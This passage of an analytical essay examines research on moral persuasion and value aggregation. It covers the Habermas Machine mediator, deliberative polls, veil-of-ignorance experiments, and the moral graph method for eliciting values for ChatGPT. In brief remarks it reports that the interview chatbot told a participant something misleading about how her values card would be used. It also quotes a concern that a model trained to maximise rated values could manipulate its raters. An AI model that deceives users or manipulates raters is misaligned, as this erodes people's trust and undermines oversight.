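The torture experiment may have had a much larger effect because the students faced a few peers directly and had to answer in front of them. People who oppose torture presumably already know that some people support it, but four fellow students are harder to dismiss than an anonymous share of the public.

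The table sets out how each condition affects people's openness and how good the evidence is.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong moral conviction | Less acceptance of opposing rulings and majorities | Good for rulings; small effect on conformity; mostly correlational |
| Treating a moral view as objective fact | Less willingness to consider giving it up | Fairly consistent, but correlational |
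| Belief in one's own moral superiority | Probably less openness | Good that people have the belief; indirect for its effect on openness |
| The other view implies criticism or demands a sacrifice | More dislike of the people who hold it; probably more resistance to the view | Moderate for dislike; weak for resistance |
| An opponent describes a relevant experience of harm | More respect for the opponent than if he offers facts | Good for respect; the researchers did not test persuasion |
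| Arguments based on the listener's own values | More support for a policy, without a change in values | Moderate for support |
| A non-judgemental exchange of stories | Small change in attitudes, lasting months | Good, from field experiments |
| A majority of peers who disagree | Large shift towards the majority, in public and in private | Good for immediate answers; weak for lasting change |

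## When do people accept a group's position over their own?

People can accept a group's position without thinking it is morally better than their own. Suppose Tom's relatives propose that his uncle pay $250 for the laptop. Anna thinks Tom is obliged to sell it to his uncle for $200, and Tom thinks he may sell it online for $300. Both might accept $250 as a compromise, although each still thinks it is the wrong price. They might also call it fair because both sides give something up. That is a moral judgement about how to settle a disagreement, and they can share it while still disagreeing about promises.

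Tom might instead accept a decision as legitimate because he thinks his family is entitled to make it. For example, he might accept their vote that an agreed price is binding. If he accepts the rule only because they voted for it, he will accept a later vote to repeal it just as readily. But if he has come to think the rule is better than his own view, he will think the repeal is a mistake, even if he goes along with it.

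### A language model as mediator

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained an AI system to write statements that people with different opinions could endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

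Participants, usually in groups of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately wrote a short opinion, and they never spoke to one another. The system drafted several group statements from these opinions, and the participants ranked the drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then drafted revised statements, which the participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

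The system used two language models, both based on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. One wrote 16 candidate statements. The other used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements, and the system then ran a simulated election to choose which one to show the group.

It counted the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which the researchers also used for the participants' real rankings. This method compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, each only as strong as its weakest victory. A statement wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

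The Schulze method also prevents similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three people in a group of five want to lower the voting age, but each prefers a different wording, while the other two agree on a statement against it. If everyone voted for one favourite, the statement against would win with two votes, because each of the other three would get only one. The Schulze method compares statements two at a time, and each of the three wordings beats the statement against by three to two.

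To compare the system with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator, gave them some training and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, which affected the ratings, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. The mediators were not professionals, and the researchers collected the data in 2023 with a model that is now very old, so the result is weak evidence of how a good mediator would compare with a current system.

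### Did people move towards the group?

Before and after the discussions, participants said whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions.

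Another 372 people rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement in their groups did not change. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation, rather than mere exposure to other people's views, reduced disagreement. These participants also skipped the stage of writing criticisms, so they had less reason to think. However, groups with a human mediator skipped that stage too, and an exploratory analysis found a similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement won.

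After each discussion, participants said whether their view had changed. They reported moving closer to the group's view 30 per cent of the time and not changing 60 per cent of the time. When choosing the text that best expressed their current view, they picked the final group statement 67 per cent of the time and their own original opinion 33 per cent of the time.

This second question comes close to asking people whether they prefer the group's position to their own. But on at least a third of occasions, people must have chosen the group statement without reporting that they had moved towards the group. They had spent only five minutes on their own opinions, which averaged 65 words, so the group statement may have expressed their existing views more fully. It would be fairer to compare the group statement with an equally polished version of the person's own opinion. Even then, the text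 that best expresses someone's view may not be the one they think is morally wisest.

### How the statements treated minorities

The researchers also measured how much weight minority opinions had in the statements, using software that placed each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, apparently because minority members had criticised the first version.

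Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. By a rough calculation, even if every minority member preferred it, about half of the majority must have too. Those majority members chose a text that probably favored their side less than the first one did. They may have thought the minority had a good point, a group statement should include everyone's views, or the revised text was better written.

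Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it came from a fair process rather than because it entirely matches their view. A follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. It also describes "meta-consensus", in which people accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, although they don't fully agree with it.

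Majorities grew in about 30 per cent of discussions and minorities in 20 to 26 per cent. A statement can therefore give a minority more than its share of the text while the group moves away from the minority's position.

### Critics and successors

Some critics think agreement was the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of what the system maximises, what data it learns from and how it combines rankings all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. People might agree less but learn more if the system maximised the number of objections they considered.

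A statement may also win everyone's agreement by saying very little. Tessler and colleagues found the machine's statements informative in small groups, but warn that a system seeking endorsement from thousands of people might write short, bland ones. Most people would probably endorse "We should treat asylum seekers fairly", for example. Tessler and colleagues also warn that participants might misrepresent their opinions to pull the statement in their direction. Someone who does this and then endorses the result has made a bargain, and hasn't necessarily accepted that the group's position is better than their own.

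Others have objected to the lack of personal contact. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. In the canvassing experiments, exchanging stories changed attitudes when arguments alone did not, so participants who never meet may miss something that would have changed their minds. But they may also be more honest, because nobody in the group can see who wrote what.

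*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion takes so much time. This might be a good way to find acceptable policies. But if Tom's representative agrees with Anna's, Tom hasn't judged whether Anna's view is better than his own. To do that, he would have to read the arguments and compare the views himself, which is the effort the system is meant to save him.

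### Four days in Dallas

People usually have much more time in a deliberative poll. The organisers survey a representative sample of the public, bring them together to hear balanced information and discuss it, then survey them again.

America in One Room, one of the best-known examples, took place in Dallas in September 2019. According to the presentation *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, 523 registered voters from 47 states attended, and another 844 people formed a control group. The participants received arguments from both sides, questioned experts who disagreed with one another, and talked in groups with trained, neutral moderators. Political Science Now's *Partisan Polarization Is Alive and Well but Is It Insurmountable?* reports that over four days they discussed more than 40 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated each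 one from 0 to 10.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, reports that the participants' views on policy became much less polarised. *America in One Room*, by NORC, the research organisation that surveyed them, reports that Democrats and Republicans moderated their views on most of the issues. Democrats' feelings towards Republicans warmed by 13 points, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14.

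The control group allows for regression to the mean, which would make some extreme answers milder anyway, but a milder view isn't necessarily a better one. Participants may also have changed their minds about a policy's effects rather than about values. A Republican who opposed immigration because of its cost to the state may support more of it after learning that the cost is lower than he thought. That is a good reason to change his rating, but it doesn't show that he now thinks another value is wiser.

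The new views seem not to have lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the experiment, includes a discussion question about why people "ultimately went back to their old views". But the participants' interest in politics did last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the participants' voting intentions and actual voting still differed from the control group's about a year later, which they attribute to greater political engagement.

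Returning to an old view does not prove that the new one was a mistake. Participants went home to friends and news channels that mostly took one side, and may have given in to pressure there. But someone who had seen an error in his old view, as Pete did when he stopped expecting more than his siblings, should have found it harder to go back.

### Briefings and social pressure

The main objection to deliberative polls is that the briefing materials or social pressure may change participants' opinions, rather than their reasoning about one another's views. The control group missed the whole event, so comparing it with the participants shows the overall effect of the four days in Dallas but can't isolate the cause.

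The organisers reply that the briefings contain competing arguments and that participants can question experts from both sides. This makes one-sided persuasion less likely, though someone still has to decide which arguments are worth including. If people change their minds because of a good briefing, they are at least responding to reasons. Giving a third group only the briefing would show how much the discussion adds.

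The organisers respond to concerns about social pressure by pointing out that participants fill in their questionnaires confidentially. That helps, but in the experiment on torture, students' private answers stayed almost exactly where the group had moved their public ones. The fall in polarisation doesn't rule out social pressure either, because when Democrats and Republicans sit at the same table, anyone who drifts towards the table's average opinion will become more moderate.

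A better test is whether separate groups move in the same direction. If people mainly follow the majority in their own group, groups that start on different sides should move apart. If they respond to the same reasons, the groups should tend to move the same way.

Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, representative of the British population, discussed nine questions in small groups with the Habermas Machine. On five of the questions, opinions tended to shift in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

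Conformity alone does not easily explain the shift on asylum, since fewer than half of the participants supported the change at the start. The researchers also found no reliable link between how far the machine's statements leaned to one side and how many people moved to that side, which is some evidence against the possibility that the machine pushed every group in the same direction. These analyses were exploratory, and there was no control group because all 200 people took part in the discussions. Participants may also have thought they were expected to give generous answers.

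### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Both procedures let people argue for whatever suits them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed preventing this by having people choose principles for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. Tom, for instance, would have to choose a rule about agreed prices before learning whether he was the seller or the uncle.

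*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested whether people judge a moral dilemma differently after imagining that they could be anyone affected by it. In one dilemma, described in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019), taking one hospital patient off oxygen would save nine earthquake victims. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the ten people, and said what they would want for themselves. When they then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, they were more likely than a control group to take the patient off oxygen and to think it morally right.

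The same exercise affected a choice between charities. For $200, one charity could cure two people of blindness in India and the other could cure one person in the United States. American participants who had done the exercise chose the Indian charity more often, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's choice with real money. Huang and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations, such as the possibility that the exercise only made people think about probabilities or imagine themselves in someone else's place.

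Participants gave these final verdicts after the veil had been lifted, so the exercise changed what they thought about the ordinary case. But it did so by asking what they would want for themselves if they didn't know which patient they would be. Someone with nine chances in ten of being an earthquake victim will naturally want the doctor to save the nine. A person who objects that doctors must not kill one patient to save others can't express this by saying what she would want for herself. If she then changes her verdict, she may have noticed that she was being partial, or she may have stopped considering her objection. The exercise helps people find a better view only if impartial self-interest is a good guide to what the doctor should do.

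The participants also had nothing to lose by standing by their choice. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested what people do when they choose a principle without knowing their own position and then learn that it works against their interests. In five studies, 2,508 participants played a tree-harvesting game in which some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant could either help the players with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

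People behind the veil of ignorance chose to help the worst-off more often in four of the five studies. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. In the exception, the researchers called the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their effects only in charts, so the verbal description seems to have mattered.

After the game, each participant got a new field and chose again. The second choice is informative when the first would no longer have benefited them. In the second study, some people had chosen to help the worst-off and then got a good field. Of these, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Others had chosen the largest harvest and then got a poor field. Of these, only 29 per cent of those who had first chosen behind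 the veil and 33 per cent of those who had known their field kept their principle.

The two groups chose to help the worst-off in different circumstances, so the result doesn't show that the veil makes people more committed to that principle. Many of those who knew they had a poor field presumably chose it because it benefited them, and so had no reason to keep it when they moved to a good one. The veil removed that motive, so the people who chose the principle behind it may have cared more about fairness to begin with. The second round was also hypothetical, so they lost nothing by keeping the principle.

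Participants' explanations fit this interpretation. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices made behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for under 7 per cent. Those who mentioned fairness were also more likely to stand by their choice. However, participants explained their choices only after making them, and some may have cited fairness because it sounds more respectable than fear of getting a bad field.

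In the fourth study, Weidinger and colleagues told people that the other players were bots. The veil still made people more likely to help the worst-off. Since bots can't be treated unfairly, some people may have been protecting themselves or acting out of habit. The veil no longer reliably affected whether people stood by their choice. We would expect this if people keep the principle of helping the worst-off for the sake of others, but with only 253 participants, the study could easily have missed an effect.

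The veil led people to maximise the total benefit in one set of experiments and to help the worst-off in the other. Differences between the dilemmas partly explain these results. In the oxygen dilemma, somebody dies whatever the doctor does, so concern for the worst-off gives no clear answer and people can choose by how many lives they would save. In the harvesting game, people had to give up part of the total to help those with the least. Still, people don't always prefer the same moral theory when they don't know their own position.

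### Consent or a comparative judgement?

When people support a statement written by the Habermas Machine, that is mainly evidence that they consent to it. Participants compared statements by how much they agreed with them, and the system searched for wording that nobody would mind too much. A deliberative poll is better at detecting whether people changed their verdict, because they rate specific policies and researchers can compare their ratings with those of a control group. But it doesn't show whether people think their new view is better than their old one, or whether they could say what was wrong with the old one.

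The harvesting game gives the best evidence of a comparative judgement, though only about fairness. Participants chose between two principles, and many kept to the principle of helping the worst-off when it no longer benefited them, although no group had voted for it and nobody could enforce it. With real money at stake in the second round, this would be fairly strong evidence that they thought the principle was fairer than the alternative. It would still not show that they had given up a view of their own, because the researchers never asked which principle they favoured before the game.

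After any of these procedures, researchers could distinguish consenting to a position from judging it better by asking people separately which position is morally better and which one the group should adopt. If Tom named his own view as better but Anna's as the one to adopt, he would only be consenting to her rule. If he named Anna's both times, he would have judged it better than his own.

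## How can judgements that one value is wiser than another be combined?

If Tom finds Anna's value wiser than his own, he has compared two values. When hundreds of people judge dozens of values, their many comparisons have to be combined into a result. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman designed a method for this and tried it in 2023 with funding from OpenAI, which was looking for ways to let the public help decide how ChatGPT behaves.

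Klingefjord and colleagues combine judgements in a moral graph, a network in which each point is a value and each arrow means that most judges found one value wiser than another in a given context. They did not want to average people's values or count votes for them, because they thought an average would give them "the fat middle of wisdom" when they wanted its "forward edge".

### From an interview to a values card

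Each participant began with one of three awkward messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

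Many people start with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asks what they pay attention to when they make such a choice themselves. If that doesn't work, it asks what good thing the rule protects, when they last lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. It turns the answers into a values card, which describes a value as a short list of what a person pays attention to when choosing by it. The card leaves out anything that matters only as a means to something else, such as whether a restaurant is open.

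The list makes it easier to see whether two people who use the same word mean the same thing. Three people who value honesty might get three different cards. One person might attend to doubts about the evidence for her claims, another to phrases a listener could misread, and the third to whether the words feel true as he speaks them. If a new card seemed to match an existing one, the software showed the participant the existing card instead. When the researchers later checked these merged cards with participants, 95 per cent felt that their card represented them well.

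The interview can also lose part of a person's view. One woman first answered that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion is murder. Asked about her own life, she recalled once thinking she was pregnant, and said she would have had an abortion. The chatbot eventually offered her a card called Religious Adherence, about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was personal to her and would not guide conversations with all users. This was misleading, since the researchers wanted the values for a single model that everyone could use. The card they print with her interview does not mention that she accepted it only for Christians.

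Some of the agreement in a moral graph may therefore come from leaving out what people disagree about. This is partly by design. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's original proposal for the method from August 2023, describes interviewing someone who starts with a "bad value" such as white supremacy until he arrives at a motive others can relate to, such as protecting his community. That may be what he cares about underneath, but two people who share this motive can still disagree violently about who belongs to their community.

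### Judging a story

GPT-4 next picks out pairs of values in which one might be a wiser version of the other, and writes a story about someone who moves from one to the other. It first describes what both values were really about, then what the new value made clear about the old one, and then how each item on the old card changes.

The researchers print one example in full, which involves the values Inspiring Discipline and Igniting Curiosity in the context of a lack of motivation. The narrator used to keep to routines and push for achievement, but felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading, and the narrator realised that curiosity can bring growth and achievement more enjoyably.

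Participants read three such stories, on themes close to their own card, and said whether the person in each had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the first report of the trial, describes a stricter rule. It lists four possible answers, including that the person had become less wise or had moved to an unrelated concern. The researchers dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered.

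In the later paper, one value counts as wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The researchers distinguish this from a shift in focus. Participants found curiosity wiser than discipline, and the researchers' interpretation is that both aim at a sense of achievement but curiosity is more effective. Participants did not rank curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, since a parent who moves from one to the other has started to care about something else.

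Participants answered a looser question than this definition poses. They had not learned to choose by the new value, and nobody asked them whether the narrator could now do without the old one. A mother might answer yes because she agrees that the stargazer had become wiser, but still want discipline for the evenings when her son is curious only about his computer game. By the definition, she does not consider curiosity wiser than discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the stories make it more likely, but not certain, that participants use "wiser" as the definition does.

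### From arrows to scores

Suppose 100 people are asked which value they go by when selling something to a relative. 45 name getting a fair price (A), 35 name being someone relatives can rely on (B), and 20 name dealing openly (C). In a plurality vote, where each person names one favourite and the option named most often wins, A wins. But when the same people compare the values two at a time, majorities find B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and C wiser than A. The moral graph then has arrows from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C.

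The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, to find the winning values in each context. It scores each point in a network by the number and the scores of the points that link to it. A value's score is the share of time that someone wandering around the graph would spend there in the long run. At each step she has an 85 per cent chance (the damping factor) of following an arrow to a wiser value, choosing at random if there is more than one. Otherwise she jumps to any of the three values at random. No arrow leads out of C, so from there she always jumps at random.

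For this graph, the scores have to satisfy three equations:

A = 0.05 + 0.283 × C

B = 0.05 + 0.283 × C + 0.425 × A

C = 0.05 + 0.283 × C + 0.425 × A + 0.85 × B

The 0.05 is each value's third of the 15 per cent chance of a jump. C has no outgoing arrow, so its 85 per cent is split equally among the three values, which gives the 0.283. A has two outgoing arrows, each carrying half of its 85 per cent, while B's only arrow carries the full 85 per cent to C. The first row of the table gives the solution, and the other rows give the solutions for different comparisons between A and C.

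| Comparison between A and C | A: fair price | B: reliability | C: openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority finds C wiser | 0.198 | 0.282 | 0.521 |
| Nobody makes the comparison | 0.184 | 0.341 | 0.474 |
| A majority finds A wiser | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

C wins in the first row even though only 20 people go by it, because the calculation doesn't use first choices. It also wins in the second row, where nobody has compared it with A. But a majority might have found A wiser than C if someone had asked. In that case, shown in the third row, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. Because this is a cycle, all three values get the same score. A researcher who has only the second row can't tell whether a full set of comparisons would have led to the first row or the third.

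The scores also depend on which pairs people happen to compare. B's score rises from 0.282 in the first row to 0.341 in the second, although nobody has changed their mind. A value that loses every comparison, as A does in the first row, gets the same score as a value that nobody has compared with anything. So an excellent value would get the lowest score if GPT-4 never wrote a story about it.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's original proposal uses an example to defend passing support along the arrows. Alice finds Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty finds Carla's wiser than hers. Alice seems to think that Betty is wise about such matters, so it may be fair to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too. The institute acknowledges that this could make the result wiser but less legitimate, because it may end up far from anything people voted for. It suggests a setting that limits how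 far support can travel.

This argument would be stronger if Betty alone decided the second arrow. In the trial, a majority of the people who read the story about Betty's and Carla's values decided it, and Alice had not said she trusted those people. Besides, Alice can admire Betty's value without trusting Betty's judgement of other people's values.

Klingefjord and colleagues say they assume that support carries over from one arrow in the graph to the next, and that this seems to hold for at least one "step". Their evidence is how participants reacted to the values directly above and below their own. But the assumption is about what follows from two steps, so one step can't test it. To test it, they would need to find arrows from A to B and from B to C, and ask people to compare A with C.

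### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained only one small cycle, whose arrows the researchers ignored when calculating the scores.

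About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, 75 per cent gained respect for the other participants, and 70 per cent learned something about other people's values. Participants whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as the rest to think that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

The Meaning Alignment Institute also emphasises agreement between the parties. It found many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat chose different values but both judged the same third value wiser than their own. However, each case requires only one person from each party, so a sample of 500 would contain many even if the parties mostly disagreed. The share of each party that supported each arrow would be more informative.

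The single small cycle is also weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because there were few chances to find one. The 85 values make 3,570 pairs, though many of these pair values from different questions and may not need comparing. If the values were divided evenly among the three questions, there would still be about 1,160 pairs within questions, and 100 arrows would cover fewer than one in ten. Most pairs would be like A and C in the second row of the table.

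GPT-4 also chose the direction of each story. Under the paper's rule, a "no" only prevented an arrow and did not reverse it. A cycle could therefore appear only if GPT-4 had proposed steps that formed one, which it was unlikely to do. So cycles may be rare partly because GPT-4 was consistent in which values it presented as wiser.

Each arrow also rests on few judgements. If 500 people judged three stories each, they could make 1,500 judgements, or about 15 per arrow. If 10 out of 15 people say that the character became wiser, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all such judges who would agree runs from 38 to 88 per cent. The people who judged a given arrow were also not a cross-section of Americans, because the software gave people stories close to their own values. That could be an advantage if they understand those values better, but it is then harder to say that an arrow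 represents what the country thinks.

The researchers also tested whether the cards would be useful for new questions. They showed participants cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and asked which were wise to apply to their own question. Participants chose the cards from their own question 38.2 per cent of the time and the others 38.3 per cent of the time. This may mean that the values apply widely. But the software had selected the cards most similar to each participant's own, whichever question they came from, so people may just have rated similar cards similarly. Or the cards may have been too general to fit one question better than another.

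### What 89 per cent of people agreed to

One result seems to show people accepting that someone else's value is better than their own. At the end of the trial, participants saw their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that other people had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. When asked, 89 per cent agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position.

The claim became stronger in later descriptions. According to the paper's abstract, 89 per cent of participants thought the final moral graph was fair. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) write that 89 per cent thought both the process and its output were fair. The researchers make a much stronger claim in an appendix to the original paper, where they write that they asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value over their own, and that in 89 per cent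 of cases they did. For this they cite the section describing the question about a fair position.

The 89 per cent of participants who accepted their value's position may have done so because they trusted the process, not because they put another person's value ahead of their own. A politician who loses an election can likewise call the count fair and still think she was the better candidate. Each participant had also just seen a value that had lost to theirs, which probably made the result easier to accept.

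The difference matters because the researchers build on the stronger version. They suggest that a superintelligent AI could one day add values to the graph and that humans could check them, partly because participants "retroactively endorsed" values that others had found wiser than theirs. To support this, they could also have asked participants which of the two values they now thought wiser, ideally without revealing which one other people had preferred, since the students in the torture experiment followed a majority so readily.

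### Stories in the other direction

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom. When a majority agrees that the character became wiser, the reason may therefore be that the story was persuasive. To test this, the researchers would have to give other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite move. The paper's appendices contain no such story and no results from one.

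It is easy to write a story that moves from curiosity to discipline. The narrator used to follow every enthusiasm, and had a telescope, a guitar and a half-finished Portuguese course. Then a music teacher made him practise scales for 20 minutes a day. A year later he could play the piece that had made him buy the guitar, and he realised that his curiosity had needed discipline. If most people said that he too had become wiser, the arrow from discipline to curiosity would mainly reflect which story GPT-4 wrote.

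In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, people moved towards rules or towards outcomes depending on which chatbot they talked to, so this is a serious possibility. It is somewhat reassuring that, in the first report, the researchers dropped only two of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes because people disagreed about the direction. But if those people had all read a story that favoured one direction, their agreement is weak evidence.

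Klingefjord and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. They write that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest replacing GPT-4's stories with real ones from participants' lives. Real stories would be harder to tailor to the conclusion, but they would not be neutral, because people who have changed their values usually describe the change as an improvement.

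### Comparison with a process based on voting

The researchers compared their method with Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic tried in 2023. In that process, people use a website called Polis to submit short comments about how an AI system should behave and to vote on one another's comments. The comments with the broadest support become principles for training the system. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that these principles, such as "The AI should be fun," are often vague.

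They ran two versions of the Polis process, each with 300 Americans. One repeated Anthropic's general question about rules for a chatbot and used the first 25 of Anthropic's starting comments. The other asked about the Christian girl considering an abortion and started with 25 people's opening answers from the moral graph trial. Participants in the moral graph trial gave more favourable answers to every relevant survey question, such as whether their submissions expressed what they cared about and whether they trusted the process.

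The second version is the fairer comparison, but the two processes still differed in almost every way. One group had a long conversation with an attentive chatbot that wrote up their values, while the other voted on raw comments, including the sort of slogans that the interviews were meant to get beyond. People may simply prefer being interviewed. To find out whether the arrows made any difference, the researchers would have to interview everyone and give everyone a card, then have half vote for the wisest card and the other half compare cards two at a time.

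They also did not ask the Polis participants an equivalent of the question about a fair position. They nevertheless conclude that the 89 per cent shows a kind of legitimacy that direct voting cannot achieve, since only winning votes contribute to the final result. The trial did not test this argument.

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, one reader's biggest question was whether the researchers knew how sensible changes to the process affected their results. The paper reports no such variations. The same reader doubted that the card format would prevent a model from pursuing values too single-mindedly. A model trained hard to produce text that people rated highly on a particular value would have an incentive to manipulate the raters, however well the card was written.

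### Did the people with experience win?

Klingefjord and colleagues claim that their method finds expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. They tested this on the abortion question by treating personal experience as a sign of expertise. They used a language model to search the interviews for people who said they had had an abortion or considered one, and found 60. These people expressed the value Informed Autonomy most often.

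The researchers then recalculated the ranking as they added more people's judgements. Informed Autonomy rose to the top by PageRank but fell slightly by direct votes. In their view, the arrows revealed what these women knew, which a vote would have hidden.

This is a nice illustration, but it covers only one value on one question. Of the 60 interviews with people who had relevant experience, only 22 per cent (about 13) produced Informed Autonomy, the value that won. The others produced 19 different values. The woman who got the Religious Adherence card would probably count as one of the 60, since she said she would have had an abortion when she thought she was pregnant. A different value won in her part of the graph, Faith-Anchored Personal Growth, which is about a person's own relationship with their faith and conscience.

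Informed Autonomy could also have risen for reasons unrelated to experience. Chatbots often advise helping people make informed choices, so GPT-4 may have written especially good stories about moving towards this value. One of the 20 values also has to come top, and there is a fair chance that it will be one that people with experience often mention.

A better test would use every value in the graph. For each one, researchers could calculate what share of the people who expressed it had relevant experience, then check whether values with a higher share ranked higher by PageRank than by votes. They would need to define relevant experience before seeing the results and repeat the test on other questions, such as parenting, where they could compare people who have raised teenagers with people who have not.

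Even a positive result would depend on treating experience as wisdom. Someone who has faced a decision usually knows things about it that others don't, but she may also need to believe that she decided well. Women who had an abortion and women who decided against one might both count as experts, yet rank the same values differently.

### What happened after the trial

The researchers acknowledge that they tested the process and not its product. In 2023 the institute warned that satisfaction would probably fall once a moral graph had consequences that some people disliked. In the 2024 paper, the researchers add that nobody knows how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. They also point out that the best value for a person may not be the best one for an AI system in the same situation. A good chatbot, for example,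 might need to attend to different things from a good therapist.

The method is also not meant for questions that one side must lose. The researchers expect these to appear as cycles, and suggest either training separate models for different groups or settling the matter another way, such as by a vote. The trial's questions were divisive, but participants were deciding how a chatbot should talk to a girl considering an abortion. People who agree that it should be kind and help her think may still want opposite abortion laws.

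After the trial, the institute planned a global version with 100 questions instead of three and estimated that paying participants and running the models would cost $50,000. The 2024 paper says the researchers were already training a model on a larger graph and would soon know whether people liked using it. *Research Applications*, the institute's list of projects, describes a large "synthetic" moral graph for this purpose. In *Wise AI*, a request for funding, Klingefjord promised a model, a dataset, an academic paper and an evaluation by paid workers. His final report there gives no results and directs readers to the institute's newsletter.

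The institute did release a model in 2024, *WiseLLama-8B*, based on Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B. It was trained on artificial conversations, in which a language model worked out what was important to attend to in each user's situation and then wrote a suitable answer. WiseLLama marks the parts of its answers that reflect a particular consideration, so users can see which values it is supposed to follow. This borrows the idea behind values cards, but the training did not use the 500 Americans' judgements about which values are wiser. The model was also released without a paper, so it does not show whether people would prefer a model trained on a moral graph.

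The Meaning Alignment Institute had not announced a second trial in its posts up to August 2025. By then its researchers had moved on to broader projects, including AI systems that would negotiate with companies on behalf of large groups of consumers. *Full-Stack Alignment* presents the moral graph as one example of a wider approach to representing values. Edelman and colleagues describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical" and say it is an open question whether the method can work with larger and more diverse populations.

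They also suggest a more ambitious use for moral graphs. AI systems may one day make decisions too fast for people to vote on, and AI representatives could then consult a graph of the public's values and negotiate on the public's behalf. For example, if a company's AI proposed building something that would displace thousands of residents, the representatives could bargain over the terms immediately. A graph like the one from the trial would be an unreliable basis for this, because the representatives would often have to choose between values that nobody had compared. The residents also might not learn which value the representatives had chosen until the company had its permit.

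## Are comparative judgements a better basis for collective values than votes?

When 10 of 15 people say that the character in a story became wiser, they have voted. Klingefjord and colleagues argue against voting on values, but they call their participants' answers votes. Their method differs from an ordinary election in the question people answer and in how the researchers combine the answers.

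The question people are asked and the method for combining their answers could each change without the other. Given the same comparisons, a researcher could run PageRank or look for a value that beats all the others. So a good argument for asking which value is wiser may not support using PageRank.

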